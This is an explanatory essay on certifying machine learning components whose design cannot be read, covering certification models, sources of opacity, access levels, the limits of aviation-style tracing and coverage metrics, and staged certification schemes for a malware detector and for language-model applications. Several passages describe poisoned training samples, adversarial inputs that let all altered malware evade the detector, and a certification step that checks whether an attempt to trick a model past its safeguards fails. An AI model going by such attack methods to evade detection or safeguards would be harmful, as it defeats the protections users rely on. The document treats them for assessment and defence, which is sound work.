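# Certifying machine learning components that cannot be read: how evidence is collected and what it can guarantee

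## What a certificate needs and what an opaque component hides

In certification, an independent body examines a product, service or process and states in writing that it has a particular property. Buyers and makers both rely on this examination because buyers usually cannot check the property themselves and makers have an interest in claiming it. The examination produces evidence, which is any recorded result that supports the claim, such as a test report, an inspection, a proof or a document. In conventional engineering, much of this evidence comes from reading the design. An inspector can see from the drawings or source code why the product should behave as its maker claims.

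Assessors mostly cannot certify a machine learning component by reading its design. A training program, not the developer, derives the rule that leads from input to output. It derives the rule from examples and stores it as a large set of numbers, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a drawing. The company that ran the training may also keep the details secret. Regulators and customers still want certificates for such components, so assessors must work out what other evidence they can collect and how strong a claim it can support.

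### Who certifies, and what exactly

The provider builds the component and applies for the certificate. A certification authority decides which property must be shown and which activities would show it. An accredited laboratory, meaning one whose competence another body has vouched for, carries out those activities on the authority's behalf and gathers the results. "Assessor" here means whoever collects and judges the evidence, whether laboratory, authority or auditor. The Global Accreditation Cooperation sits above the accreditors and, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has taken over the roles of two older international bodies.

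ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines an activity as third-party only if whoever performs it is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. A consultant who tests a product on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control is still doing first-party work, so an outside name on a report does not by itself show that the testing was independent.

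What the authority writes down before anyone tests anything is the certification model. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, give it as a triple:

CM = ⟨p, ToC, E⟩

Here p is the property, which in their scheme is non-functional, meaning a quality such as confidentiality or robustness rather than the system's purpose. ToC is the target of certification, the exact artefact or process that the certificate covers. E is the evidence collection model, the procedure that the laboratory will carry out. In their example of ordinary software, the property is confidentiality, the target is a cloud application and the evidence collection model is a set of test cases.

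Suppose the application holds payroll records for several firms. The laboratory might test the release that the provider submitted by logging in as an employee of one firm and requesting another firm's records, replaying an expired session, and checking that traffic between browser and server is encrypted. If the release passes every test, the authority can certify that it keeps records confidential, to the extent that those tests can show it. Changing any element of the triple changes what the certificate means.

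Software certification of this kind goes back to the 1980s, when the US Department of Defense issued the criteria known as the Orange Book. Anisetti and colleagues think machine learning complicates all three parts of a certificate, which are the target, the property and the evidence. The target is usually a list of components with unambiguous behaviour, which a trained model does not offer. The property is usually defined independently of how it is checked, but "robustness" in a malware detector means little until someone specifies how the assessor will craft the hostile inputs. The evidence usually comes from running the finished application, but with machine learning much depends on how the model was made. They therefore propose collecting evidence separately on the data, the training process and the model.

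### How training sets the parameters

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, describe the standard arrangement for recognising images. The pixel values of a photograph enter a first layer of units called neurons. Each neuron in the following layer takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The last layer gives the answer, "dog" or "car". The weights are the model's parameters. If x is the input and Φ stands for all the parameters together, the output is y = f(x, Φ). Training is a search for values of Φ that make the outputs agree with the correct answers z on a set of labelled examples:

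min over Φ of Σ loss(yᵢ, zᵢ)

The loss is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. Training usually searches for weights that give a low loss by stochastic gradient descent. This method starts from random weights and runs a batch of examples through the network. It then calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes (these slopes together are the gradient) and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps batch by batch, over many passes through the data.

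People choose the data, the layout of the network, the loss and settings such as the step size, but they do not choose the weights. Developers of large language models add further rounds of training, called fine-tuning, partly to suppress harmful abilities that the model learned from internet text. The data, code, settings, computing runs and later adjustments together make up the training pipeline.

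In classic software, a human specifies the logic, and the assessor can check the program against that specification. In machine learning, the user specifies only the framework. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) notes that developers often use machine learning precisely because the problem is too complex for anyone to formulate by hand. In such cases, the assessor has neither a readable program nor a full written account of what the right program would do.

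### Four sources of opacity

"Black box" is used loosely for several different problems. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy on the part of the observer, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which people apply them. Illiteracy matters less here because an assessor ought to be technically literate. The characteristics of the algorithms and the scale of their use are worth treating separately, and certification adds the problem of missing records. Demanding more access helps an assessor much more with some of the four remaining sources of opacity than with others.

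The first difficulty is that a network's parameters have no readable meaning. A line of source code usually has a name, a comment or at least an intention that a reviewer can reconstruct. A weight of 0.0317 between two neurons has none of these, and its effect depends on thousands of other weights. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even an examiner with every weight and the full architecture may not find the causal path behind a given output. Researchers have partial methods for working out what some internal parts of a network do. These methods require access to the weights, but access alone is not enough to explain the network's behavior.

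Scale would still be an obstacle even if every parameter had a clear meaning. A person reading one parameter per second without stopping would need about 3,200 years to get through a model with a hundred billion of them, and current models have hundreds of billions or trillions. The training data are also too large for anyone to check exhaustively. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the related point that a person fully competent to understand the machine in principle may still be unable to examine all of it in practice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same limit for organisations, where a system's individual components are comprehensible but the whole is too large for the reviewing institution to handle. Automating the review or asking a narrower question helps, but more access, if anything,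 makes the problem worse because it gives reviewers more to examine.

Commercial secrecy is the only source of opacity that access removes completely, since it exists only because somebody withholds something. But access can be hard to get. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes the training procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and notes that the risk assessment section of California's privacy statute does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets. By contrast, the EU's AI Act gives a notified body (its term for a third-party assessor) access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of verifying conformity have proved insufficient (European Commission, *Annex 7*).

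Some evidence is unavailable because nobody recorded it. Winter and colleagues note that reproducing a particular training result would require fixed random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training, and an allowance for numerical rounding. If the provider did not log the seeds, or cannot say which version of the data went into which run, an assessor with full access can discover that this information is missing but cannot recover it. The assessor cannot infer it from the surviving records either. Cen and Alur stress that the same training data can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, and that the same is true of a training procedure alone. The remedy is to keep records before and during training, which does not help with a model that already exists.

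*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives a sceptical reply, pointing out that whoever deploys an algorithm also chose it, and so controls how much technical opacity there is. Opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, owners can often disclose useful information even about models that are hard to explain, and opacity can shield owners from accountability. Assessors should therefore check claims that a model cannot be explained. This argument seems right for tasks like credit scoring, where a short formula may do nearly as well, but it is much weaker for tasks like reading images or text. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues, on the other hand, that allowing only interpretable models would cap performance and so forgo the safety improvements that machine learning could bring.

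### What the assessor gets to see

Access removes some kinds of opacity but not others, so the amount of access an assessor has matters. The standard terms for levels of access come from software testing and security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI systems and adds a category.

An assessor with black-box access can only design inputs, submit them and see the outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions and count the errors. Cen and Alur compare black-box assessment to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its parts.

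Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible output or the activations (the values that neurons take) at selected points. An assessor who sees the probabilities can tell whether changing the input made a forbidden answer more likely, even when the visible answer stayed the same, and can use this to guide a search for failures.

White-box access gives an assessor the model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. The assessor can, for example, train a copy on a handful of examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer had suppressed comes back. A provider who fears theft of the weights can offer nearly the same access by letting the assessor run any analysis through an interface that prevents copying them. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and class it as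 a very light grey box.

They add a category called outside-the-box access, which covers how the model is made and used: source code, training data, documentation, settings, deployment details, and the provider's test results. Facebook's news feed is an example of where an assessor could have used such access. Around 2017, one of the objective functions behind the feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". According to Cen and Alur, the company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic or low-quality news. An outsider who read the objective function could have asked about the factor of five at the start. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021.

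Definitions of "white-box" vary, so a certificate that mentions white-box testing should state what the assessor saw. Cen and Alur include source code and the training procedure in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify them separately as "outside-the-box" access. The separation is useful because a provider can share the weights and withhold the training history, or do the reverse.

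Researchers still dispute how much access is enough, though the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum because only the trained model provides evidence about the specific system that people will use. They add that black-box tests can be applied across architectures without revealing trade secrets, but accept that this access cannot reveal the developer's intentions or practices. Casper and colleagues object to treating black-box access as sufficient, and experiments are needed to show how much deeper access adds in practice. Some proposals tie the strength of an assessment's conclusion to the access behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four assurance levels for the most advanced AI systems. The lowest takes a few weeks and relies on queries through a programming interface plus some non-public information. The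 next takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. The third is a multi-year engagement with white-box access.

### The case that networks are not black boxes

Winter and colleagues, writing from the testing and certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and the machine learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, intend to issue certificates themselves. They argue that deep networks are complicated but would be better called "glass boxes" than black boxes, since anyone with the file can see what each component computes. Every operation is basic arithmetic that an examiner can trace and repeat. A trained network is also a deterministic function, so the same input gives the same output. (A chatbot's replies vary because the program around the network picks words at random from its output probabilities.) In their view, if users face a black box, it is because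 the owner has restricted access. They also claim that a true black box, with no view of internal states, would make certification impossible, because an examiner would have to try every possible input to be sure of its behaviour.

Winter and colleagues are right about access and traceability. A provider who says "nobody can look inside" is describing a business decision. Deterministic arithmetic also makes a model easier to assess than a human decision-maker, because the assessor can freeze the model, repeat a test exactly and examine the intermediate values. But being able to trace a computation is weaker than understanding it, and they concede that the interactions among so many operations make it infeasible for a human to comprehend the decision process as a whole. Their argument deals with secrecy but not with unreadable parameters or scale.

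Their audit catalogue validates the data and algorithms that led to the model, and they call interpreting the trained model itself "non-constructive". The catalogue also requires the model to meet minimum performance levels on a representative test set with statistical significance, which an assessor can measure from inputs and outputs alone. A black box can therefore be certified for a statistical claim about a defined population of inputs, though not for a guarantee about every possible input. The catalogue covers only models trained on labelled examples, in applications where a failure could cause at most limited, non-permanent harm.

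## Why tracing, code review and coverage stop working

DO-178C, the software standard for civil aviation, specifies the evidence that developers must produce, so it shows what an assessor loses when nobody can read the design. The requirements increase with the harm that a failure could cause, from level D for minor effects to level A for catastrophic ones. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, reviewers read the code, and testers measure how much of it their tests exercise.

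Tracing, code review and coverage all work well on a simple function, such as a warning that must sound when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. An engineer can write this requirement in a sentence and implement it in a few lines of code.

### Tracing requirements to code

Under DO-178C, developers refine requirements in stages. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe system-level requirements that give the overall intent, high-level requirements that add architecture and safety, and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Developers must then link each requirement to its code and tests in both directions. Tracing from requirements to code catches omissions, such as a gear warning that nobody implemented, while tracing from code back to requirements catches functions that nobody asked for, such as a leftover debugging routine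 that silences alarms.

Now suppose a trained network produces the warning from a camera image. Its weights have no readable meaning, so an assessor can't point to the ones that implement the 500-foot threshold or show that the rest add no other behaviour. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) concludes that tracing can no longer show that the implementation is complete. The usual activities also can't rule out unintended behaviour, which might come from mislabelled data or a poor training process.

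Luettig and colleagues suggest that data could replace the low-level requirements. The developer would trace a high-level requirement to requirements on data and performance, and then to particular data sets, training settings and validation measures. The assessor could follow this trace, but only as far as the data set. The researchers acknowledge that a gap remains between the stated requirements and what the trained system does.

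### The missing specification

Tracing also needs a complete requirement to start from. The gear warning has one, but runway detection, an example from Vidot and colleagues, does not. The requirement "recognise a runway" does not specify which arrays of pixels count as runways, and no text or formal model can set out every way a runway might look to a camera, given all the possible weather, light and sensor errors. Developers therefore supply millions of images and hope that these will fill in what the written requirement leaves out. They also have to describe the operational design domain (the range of conditions in which the detector must work) and argue that the images represent it properly.

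Adding a number to the requirement helps only to a limited extent. Luettig and colleagues consider a requirement that a model recognise an object with 98% probability. Tests can show that the model meets this figure on a particular data set, but safety depends on what happens in the other 2% of cases and on data that nobody has tested. A 2% miss rate spread across all runways might be tolerable if the camera takes another image a second later. However, a detector that always misses one airport's runway could meet the same requirement.

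The problem arises even in very simple systems. Luettig and colleagues built a network for aircraft cabin and emergency lighting that identifies which lamp is plugged into the electronics from its current and voltage. They studied the factors that affect the current-voltage curve and collected laboratory measurements. Additional testing then revealed a different type of green LED whose curve resembled a blue LED's, so a second network meant to flag unfamiliar devices did not flag it. Their safety argument lists the completeness of the operational design domain as an unresolved weakness.

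Some networks do have a full specification. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and uses a compact network to replace a slower conventional algorithm. In a case like this, the old algorithm can supply the right answer for any input a tester chooses, although the network's weights are still untraceable.

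SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, in 2021, was a statement of concerns that raised these objections (SAE AIR6988 / EUROCAE ER-022). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, contrasts conventional engineering, which works from requirements, with machine learning, which works from data and produces a low-level design that does not trace back to functional needs.

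According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement concluded that traditional development assurance methods are not enough on their own. Under that wording, the old methods still apply to the conventional software around a model, and aviation authorities now also ask for evidence about the learning process.

### Reviewing the code

In a code review, another engineer reads the program against its requirements and looks for mistakes that the tests might miss. A reviewer of the gear warning could notice that the program compares feet with metres, or that a condition in the code silences the alarm on one particular date, which a tester would be unlikely to try.

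According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from an aviation, rail and car industry working group (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), data rather than instructions essentially determine how a network behaves. A reviewer therefore cannot read conditions in the weights as they would in conventional code. They can confirm that the code multiplies and adds correctly without learning whether the network recognises runways.

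It is still worth reviewing the conventional code around the model, which prepares the images and acts on the answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that developers train a network on powerful computers and then run it on limited hardware in the aircraft, and that differences between the two can introduce subtle discrepancies. For example, if the aircraft's software supplies an image's colours in a different order from the training software, the network may perform badly even though its weights are unchanged. A reviewer can find that sort of error, but finding an error in what the network learned requires examining more than code. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that the notion of a specification must now include the data and the learning process.

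### Measuring coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure coverage to see what the tests left out. If a statement never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the statement should not be there.

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. One test at 400 feet with the gear up would execute every line of the gear warning. MC/DC also requires a test at 600 feet with the gear up and another at 400 feet with the gear down, neither of which should sound the alarm.

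A small network shows why these measures fail. Suppose that it must report how far two altimeters disagree, given their readings p and q in hundreds of feet. With x = (p, q), the whole program consists of two matrix products:

h = max(0, W₁x)

y = W₂h

Let the rows of W₁ be (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let W₂ be (1, 1). The first layer then computes p − q and q − p and replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer adds the results, which gives the size of the disagreement between the readings. For readings of 3 and 1, the hidden values are 2 and 0, and the output is 2, which is correct. This one test runs both lines of code, so it achieves 100% statement coverage.

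Suppose instead that training had left the second row of W₁ at (0, 0). The same test would still give 2 and achieve 100% coverage, but with readings of 1 and 3, the faulty network would detect no disagreement. MC/DC would not help, because even if the programmer wrote the max as an explicit "if" applied to each hidden value in turn, this single test would take both branches.

Ordinary code for the same task would have one line returning p − q when p is larger and another returning q − p otherwise. The test with readings of 3 and 1 would never reach the second line, and a coverage tool would flag that line as untested. The network handles the two cases through its numbers, which coverage tools do not examine. Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can achieve full coverage.

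### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed a repair called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a chosen threshold:

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the value of neuron n on input x, and t is the threshold. In the altimeter network with t = 0, readings of 3 and 1 activate one hidden neuron and the output neuron, so coverage is two thirds. A tester who saw that the other hidden neuron was idle would try a case in which the second reading is higher. This works here because each hidden neuron handles one recognisable case, but training does not guarantee that neurons will do so.

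Coverage also depends heavily on the chosen threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduces coverage on the same activations from 4/6 to 1/6. Published figures vary widely. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, whereas *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons. The 2019 paper notes that corner-case behaviour can still appear after coverage reaches 100%.

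Researchers responded with finer measures. Some divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others are modelled on MC/DC and check whether a change of sign in one neuron affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six such measures and describes its use on several networks, including TaxiNet, which guides taxiing aircraft.

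Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults. They took two standard attack algorithms, which search for small input changes that make a network answer wrongly, and altered them to also spread activity across more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight models that classified digits or photographs or predicted steering angles. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the test images less natural. The researchers do not call the measure useless, and they point out that ordinary code coverage may not correlate with defect detection either.

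*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) meets much of the objection that successful attacks are a poor stand-in for faults, because it uses ordinary test images. The study drew random samples of 100 to 1,000 images and counted the faults in each, treating a cluster of similar misclassified images as one fault. To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers retrained a network on 85% of the images in one cluster. On average, the retrained network correctly classified 67% of the remaining images in that cluster, compared with 28% of the images in other clusters.

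Across four of the networks, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and only 2 of 20 comparisons were statistically significant. A measure of how varied the images were, which requires no access to the tested network's neurons, did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39. Those are still too weak to justify a certificate.

Coverage does not seem to guide improvement well either. Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained models on tests from a coverage-guided tool and found that quality did not rise in step with coverage (*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, 2020, as recounted in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). Coverage may not explain the early promise of these methods. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*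 (2019) attributes the faults that earlier high-coverage testing found mainly to the search for hostile inputs, which it argues would have found them anyway.

Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer measure from 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely neuron values spread. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. Two inputs that give a neuron values of +10 and −10 produce a variance of 100. Adding inputs that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

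NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any input that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The final variance is 62.5 if the tester runs the ±5 inputs first and 100 if the ±10 inputs come first. In experiments on real networks, the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues think the underlying difficulty is that networks have no discrete units like the statements and branches of ordinary programs.

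They also defend coverage against some of its critics, arguing that a suite made up only of edge cases can find many faults while covering little. That is fair, since coverage was originally meant to show what the tests had left out. But it doesn't serve that purpose for networks either. An engineer who finds an unused line of code can look for the requirement behind it and decide whether to add a test, correct the requirements or delete the line. An inactive neuron has no requirement behind it, so the engineer has little basis for deciding what to do.

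### Why the pipeline is hard to inspect

An assessor who cannot read a model might try to inspect its training pipeline instead. Training turns data into weights somewhat as a compiler turns source code into an executable program, so the data seems like the natural thing to review.

The first obstacle to reviewing the data is its size. One person who spent ten seconds on each of two million runway images would need about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years. A team could do this and would find wrong labels, but it could easily overlook conditions missing from the images, such as runways under fresh snow. Luettig and colleagues, who applied draft guidance from the European aviation regulator to their LED system, say they lack a reliable method for confirming that a data set suits its operational design domain. They found it especially hard to say how much data is enough.

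If developers automate the review, aviation rules require them to qualify the tool, meaning to show that it is dependable, unless they check its output themselves. Luettig and colleagues consider such checking futile with thousands of data sets. Developers could use a second tool to check the output, but that tool would also need to be qualified.

With conventional software, an assessor can often recompile the source code and compare the result with the delivered program. Retraining a model seldom allows such an exact comparison. Even if the provider fixes the random seeds and the order of the data, the graphics chips that do the calculations can introduce differences. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics chip divides long sums among many processors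 and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The resulting differences start out tiny but can grow, because each training step builds on the weights from the step before.

An assessor who retrains a model and gets different weights cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the provider misreported anything. Cryptographic checks on the training run are meant to address this. Comparing the two models' test scores is easier, but similar scores do not show that the models behave alike on other inputs.

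The provider may not have access to the whole pipeline. Many developers adapt a model that another firm has trained to their own task, which saves data and computing time. If the other firm keeps its data and training methods secret, the provider can document only the adaptation. The aviation industry has a similar difficulty with specialised machine learning chips, whose makers are reluctant to disclose the internal architecture.

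Luettig and colleagues argue that the firm adapting the model needs to know what its original developer assumed in training, and that the original developer needs to know something about the conditions of use. They are unsure whether existing practice for bought-in software will be enough. A general-purpose model makes this exchange harder, because its developer probably trained it without any particular aircraft or runway in mind. The base model may also change after the assessment. In aviation, any update to certified software triggers recertification, but if the base model runs on the original developer's servers, the developer could update it without the adapting firm knowing.

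## Dividing the evidence between data, training and model

An assessor who cannot inspect a whole training pipeline can still ask narrower questions about parts of it, such as whether anybody planted misleading examples in the data or whether the developer took precautions against attack during training. Anisetti and colleagues use this idea in their certification scheme, which gives separate verdicts on the data, the training process and the model. If the provider keeps its data secret, the assessor can still examine the model.

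### Three certification models

An ordinary certificate rests on one certification model, the triple of property, target and evidence procedure. This scheme has three:

CM = {CM_data, CM_process, CM_model}, where each CM_i = ⟨p_i, ToC_i, E_i⟩

Suppose the authority wants to certify integrity. The laboratory would check that nobody can alter the training set and that nobody can tamper with the packaged model file. These are separate claims, and a provider could easily satisfy one and fail the other.

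Inspecting the training data is the least familiar part for a software assessor. Anisetti and colleagues compare it to assessing a programmer's experience and skills, which software certification ignores. Certification can ignore them because assessors can read the program itself, which they can't do with a trained model.

### Why the property has to name its test

Laboratories can check some properties without first agreeing on a method. For example, a table of personal records is k-anonymous if each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 others in the table. Anyone who counts the matching rows correctly will get the same answer.

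A robustness result depends on the attack used in the test. A malware detector may withstand one way of disguising malware and fail against another, so two laboratories using different attacks could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Anisetti and colleagues therefore include the test in the definition of the property. For instance, a claim that the training set contains no planted samples must specify the technique used to look for them.

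Privacy needs the same treatment. In one test, an attacker tries to work out from the model's predictions whether a particular record was in the training set. If the application returns only a label, without probabilities, this attack fails and privacy is counted as preserved, even though the developer added no protection. That conclusion would no longer hold if another attack succeeded using only labels.

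In follow-up work described in Bena (2024), the group applied the scheme to its own malware detector and compared it with two others. The "privacy" score measures how much the detector collects from the user's computer. System-wide readings such as total processor use score 1, readings about individual programs score 2, and needing administrator rights adds 1. A detector passes if it scores 2 or less. One rival scored 4, with 1 point for reading program files and 3 for using administrator rights to monitor each program's calls to the operating system. A buyer who saw only the word "privacy" on a certificate could not tell whether it referred to this data collection or to protection of the training data.

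*Continuous Certification of Non-Functional Properties Across System Changes*, by Anisetti, Ardagna and Bena, holds that a valid certificate needs a certification model from a trusted authority, a correct description of the system and its property, and evidence that the system has the property. If the property is defined as passing the test, a pass always meets the third requirement. The drawback is that this leaves open the hard question of whether the property, as the authority wrote it, is the one buyers care about.

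### The malware detector

Anisetti and colleagues demonstrate the scheme on their own malware detector. This neural network takes readings of a computer's processor, memory, disk and network use over one minute and classifies the running program as malware or legitimate. The training set combined real recordings with synthetic ones from a second network trained to imitate them. The property under test is robustness against inference-time attacks, in which an attacker alters the readings so that the trained detector classifies malware as legitimate.

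| Stage | What the property requires | What the laboratory does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No poisoned samples | Searches the training set for them | None found: pass |
| Training process | Use of adversarial training and randomised smoothing | Inspects the training code and checkpoints | Neither used: fail |
| Trained model | Recall above 0.95 on adversarial samples | Sends altered malware samples to the detector | Recall of 0: fail |

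Poisoned samples are examples that an attacker plants in the training set so that certain malware will later pass as harmless. Adversarial training adds altered malware to the training set with the correct label, and randomised smoothing adds random noise to inputs. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training. Recall is the share of malware that the detector catches, so a recall of 0 on altered samples means that it classified all of them as harmless. The follow-up work reports a recall of 0.9973 on ordinary malware, or about 3 misses per 1,000 samples, so testing only on ordinary malware would have made the detector look excellent.

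The attack alone was enough to refuse the model a certificate, but Anisetti and colleagues argue that the other two checks help users understand the failure. The training code contained no step that labelled altered malware as malware, so the network had not been trained to recognise it. The provider could try adding such samples, retraining and repeating the attack. An assessor who had only the recall of 0 would know that the detector was broken but not where to start fixing it.

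The explanation is plausible, but Anisetti and colleagues did not retrain the detector to confirm it, and the same attack might have defeated a hardened version too. The clean training set offers limited reassurance, because poisoning happens before training and the certified property concerns attacks on the finished detector. At most, finding no planted samples makes it less likely that they caused the failure, and only to the extent that the search could find them.

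More generally, inspecting the training process can show that a developer used a hardening technique, but not that the technique worked. In the follow-up work, the process check requires adversarial samples to make up at least 0.01% of the training set. The detector's training set had 64,871 samples, so seven adversarial ones would have been enough. The check would also fail a developer who used a hardening method the authority had not listed, even if the resulting model resisted every attack. The model is also tested, so nobody has to rely on the process check alone, but this safeguard works only if the certificate depends on passing that test.

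### Rules for combining the results

Anisetti and colleagues let the authority either issue a separate certificate for each stage that passes or merge the three verdicts into a single certificate under rules set in advance. They do not say what those rules should be, though the choice matters a great deal.

The follow-up work issues a certificate if the evidence succeeds for at least one stage:

award = data OR process OR model

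Under this rule, the detector in the table would have been certified as robust against attack because its training data were clean, even though it missed every altered sample. Requiring all three passes would prevent that, but it would also exclude any model that resisted every attack without using the listed techniques, and any provider that kept its training secret.

The evidence that has to pass should depend on what the certificate claims. If the claim is about behaviour, such as robustness, the trained model should have to pass, and evidence about the data and training can strengthen or explain the result. If the claim is about how the provider made the model, such as that nobody altered the training set, the data and process evidence has to pass, and testing the outputs cannot replace it. When the authority is unsure, separate certificates are the safest choice because a buyer can see,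 for example, that the data passed but the model did not.

The same detector did earn a robustness certificate in the follow-up work, under a new definition. The group ran an attack there too, changing the recorded readings directly, and at some settings all 100 malware samples evaded detection. But the new definition counted a detector as robust if an attacker could alter its input only by taking complete control of the victim's computer. The group argued that the detector would catch the malware before it gained that control.

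That may be right, and a certificate can reasonably consider what attackers can do in practice, but malware could change a computer's disk and processor readings without controlling the computer, just by working more slowly. The group acknowledges this and calls it challenging for the attacker, but reports no test of it. So the detector that failed in 2023 passed in 2024 because the authority, a role the researchers played themselves, decides what "robust" means.

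Anisetti and colleagues also leave open how to combine certificates when an application contains several models or data pipelines. This matters because a robust detector is of little use if another component feeds it false readings. They suggest adapting existing methods for combining certificates, but leave the details for future work.

### Applications with no single right answer

In May 2026, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues extended their approach to applications based on large language models in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*. A malware detector has a correct answer for each program, but a language model that writes a configuration file or explains a security report can produce many acceptable answers, and may give a different one each time.

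One scheme divides the evidence into four dimensions. The first is pre-training, which is large-scale training on general text. The second is adaptation, which fits the model to a particular task through further training or through examples in the prompt. The third is inference, which covers the prompts the application sends and the answers it gets back. The fourth is the artefact, which is whatever the model produces for use elsewhere, such as code or a decision. Where developers adapt a model only through its prompt, the scheme merges adaptation with inference, because both happen when the application runs.

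The certification model becomes a pair, CM = (p, B). The property p is now just a label, and its content is in B, a map of every behaviour the authority would accept. Each point on the map is a verification step, which pairs something to examine with a way of examining it.

The map is a hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can join one group of points to another group, not just one point to another. The authority can therefore require a laboratory to complete several checks together before moving on, or mark two behaviours as equally acceptable.

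Bena and colleagues illustrate this with an application that writes deployment files, which tell a cloud platform how to run a service. The laboratory asks for a file for a service that must stay available if part of it fails. If the model specifies several copies of the service without balancing the load between them, the laboratory next checks that the file provides a way to route traffic among the copies. If the model specifies a load balancer that adds and removes copies as needed, the laboratory checks that the file sets a minimum and a maximum number of copies. A rule called a guard determines the next step from the evidence collected in the current one.

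The laboratory follows one branch as far as it can, then returns and tries another. It abandons a branch if a step fails. At the end, it removes from the map the steps that failed or never ran, along with any others that have no purpose without them. The authority issues a certificate if at least one complete route remains from a starting check to the final verdict.

In the worked example, the laboratory confirms that an attempt to trick the model past its safeguards failed. It also finds that the generated file specifies 11 copies, routes traffic between them, checks their health every ten seconds and restarts them when they fail. A check that uses a simple prompt ends in an error, and the load balancer check never runs because the model chose the other design. The laboratory prunes both checks, and the application gets its certificate.

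Removing the load balancer check is harmless because the check was irrelevant to the file the model wrote, but removing the failed check is more worrying. The certificate includes both the original map and the pruned one, so a careful reader could see that both steps are missing from the pruned one. But the scheme records errors separately, and the pruned map does not distinguish a failed step from an unnecessary one. Including the error log in the certificate would fix this.

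The example also has its own rule for combining evidence:

award = (pre-training AND adaptation) OR (adaptation AND inference AND artefact)

The second route is demanding, but the first would allow a certificate of robustness without any test of the model's output, which was also the problem with the earlier either-or rule. The scheme does not require the first route, so an authority could leave it out.

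Writing the map is a lot of work because, as Bena and colleagues acknowledge, the authority must define the complete set of acceptable behaviours by hand. They hope to automate part of this. Any omission could also count against a good application. If the model kept the service available by a third method that was not on the map, the laboratory would have no route to follow.

### The order-bias experiment

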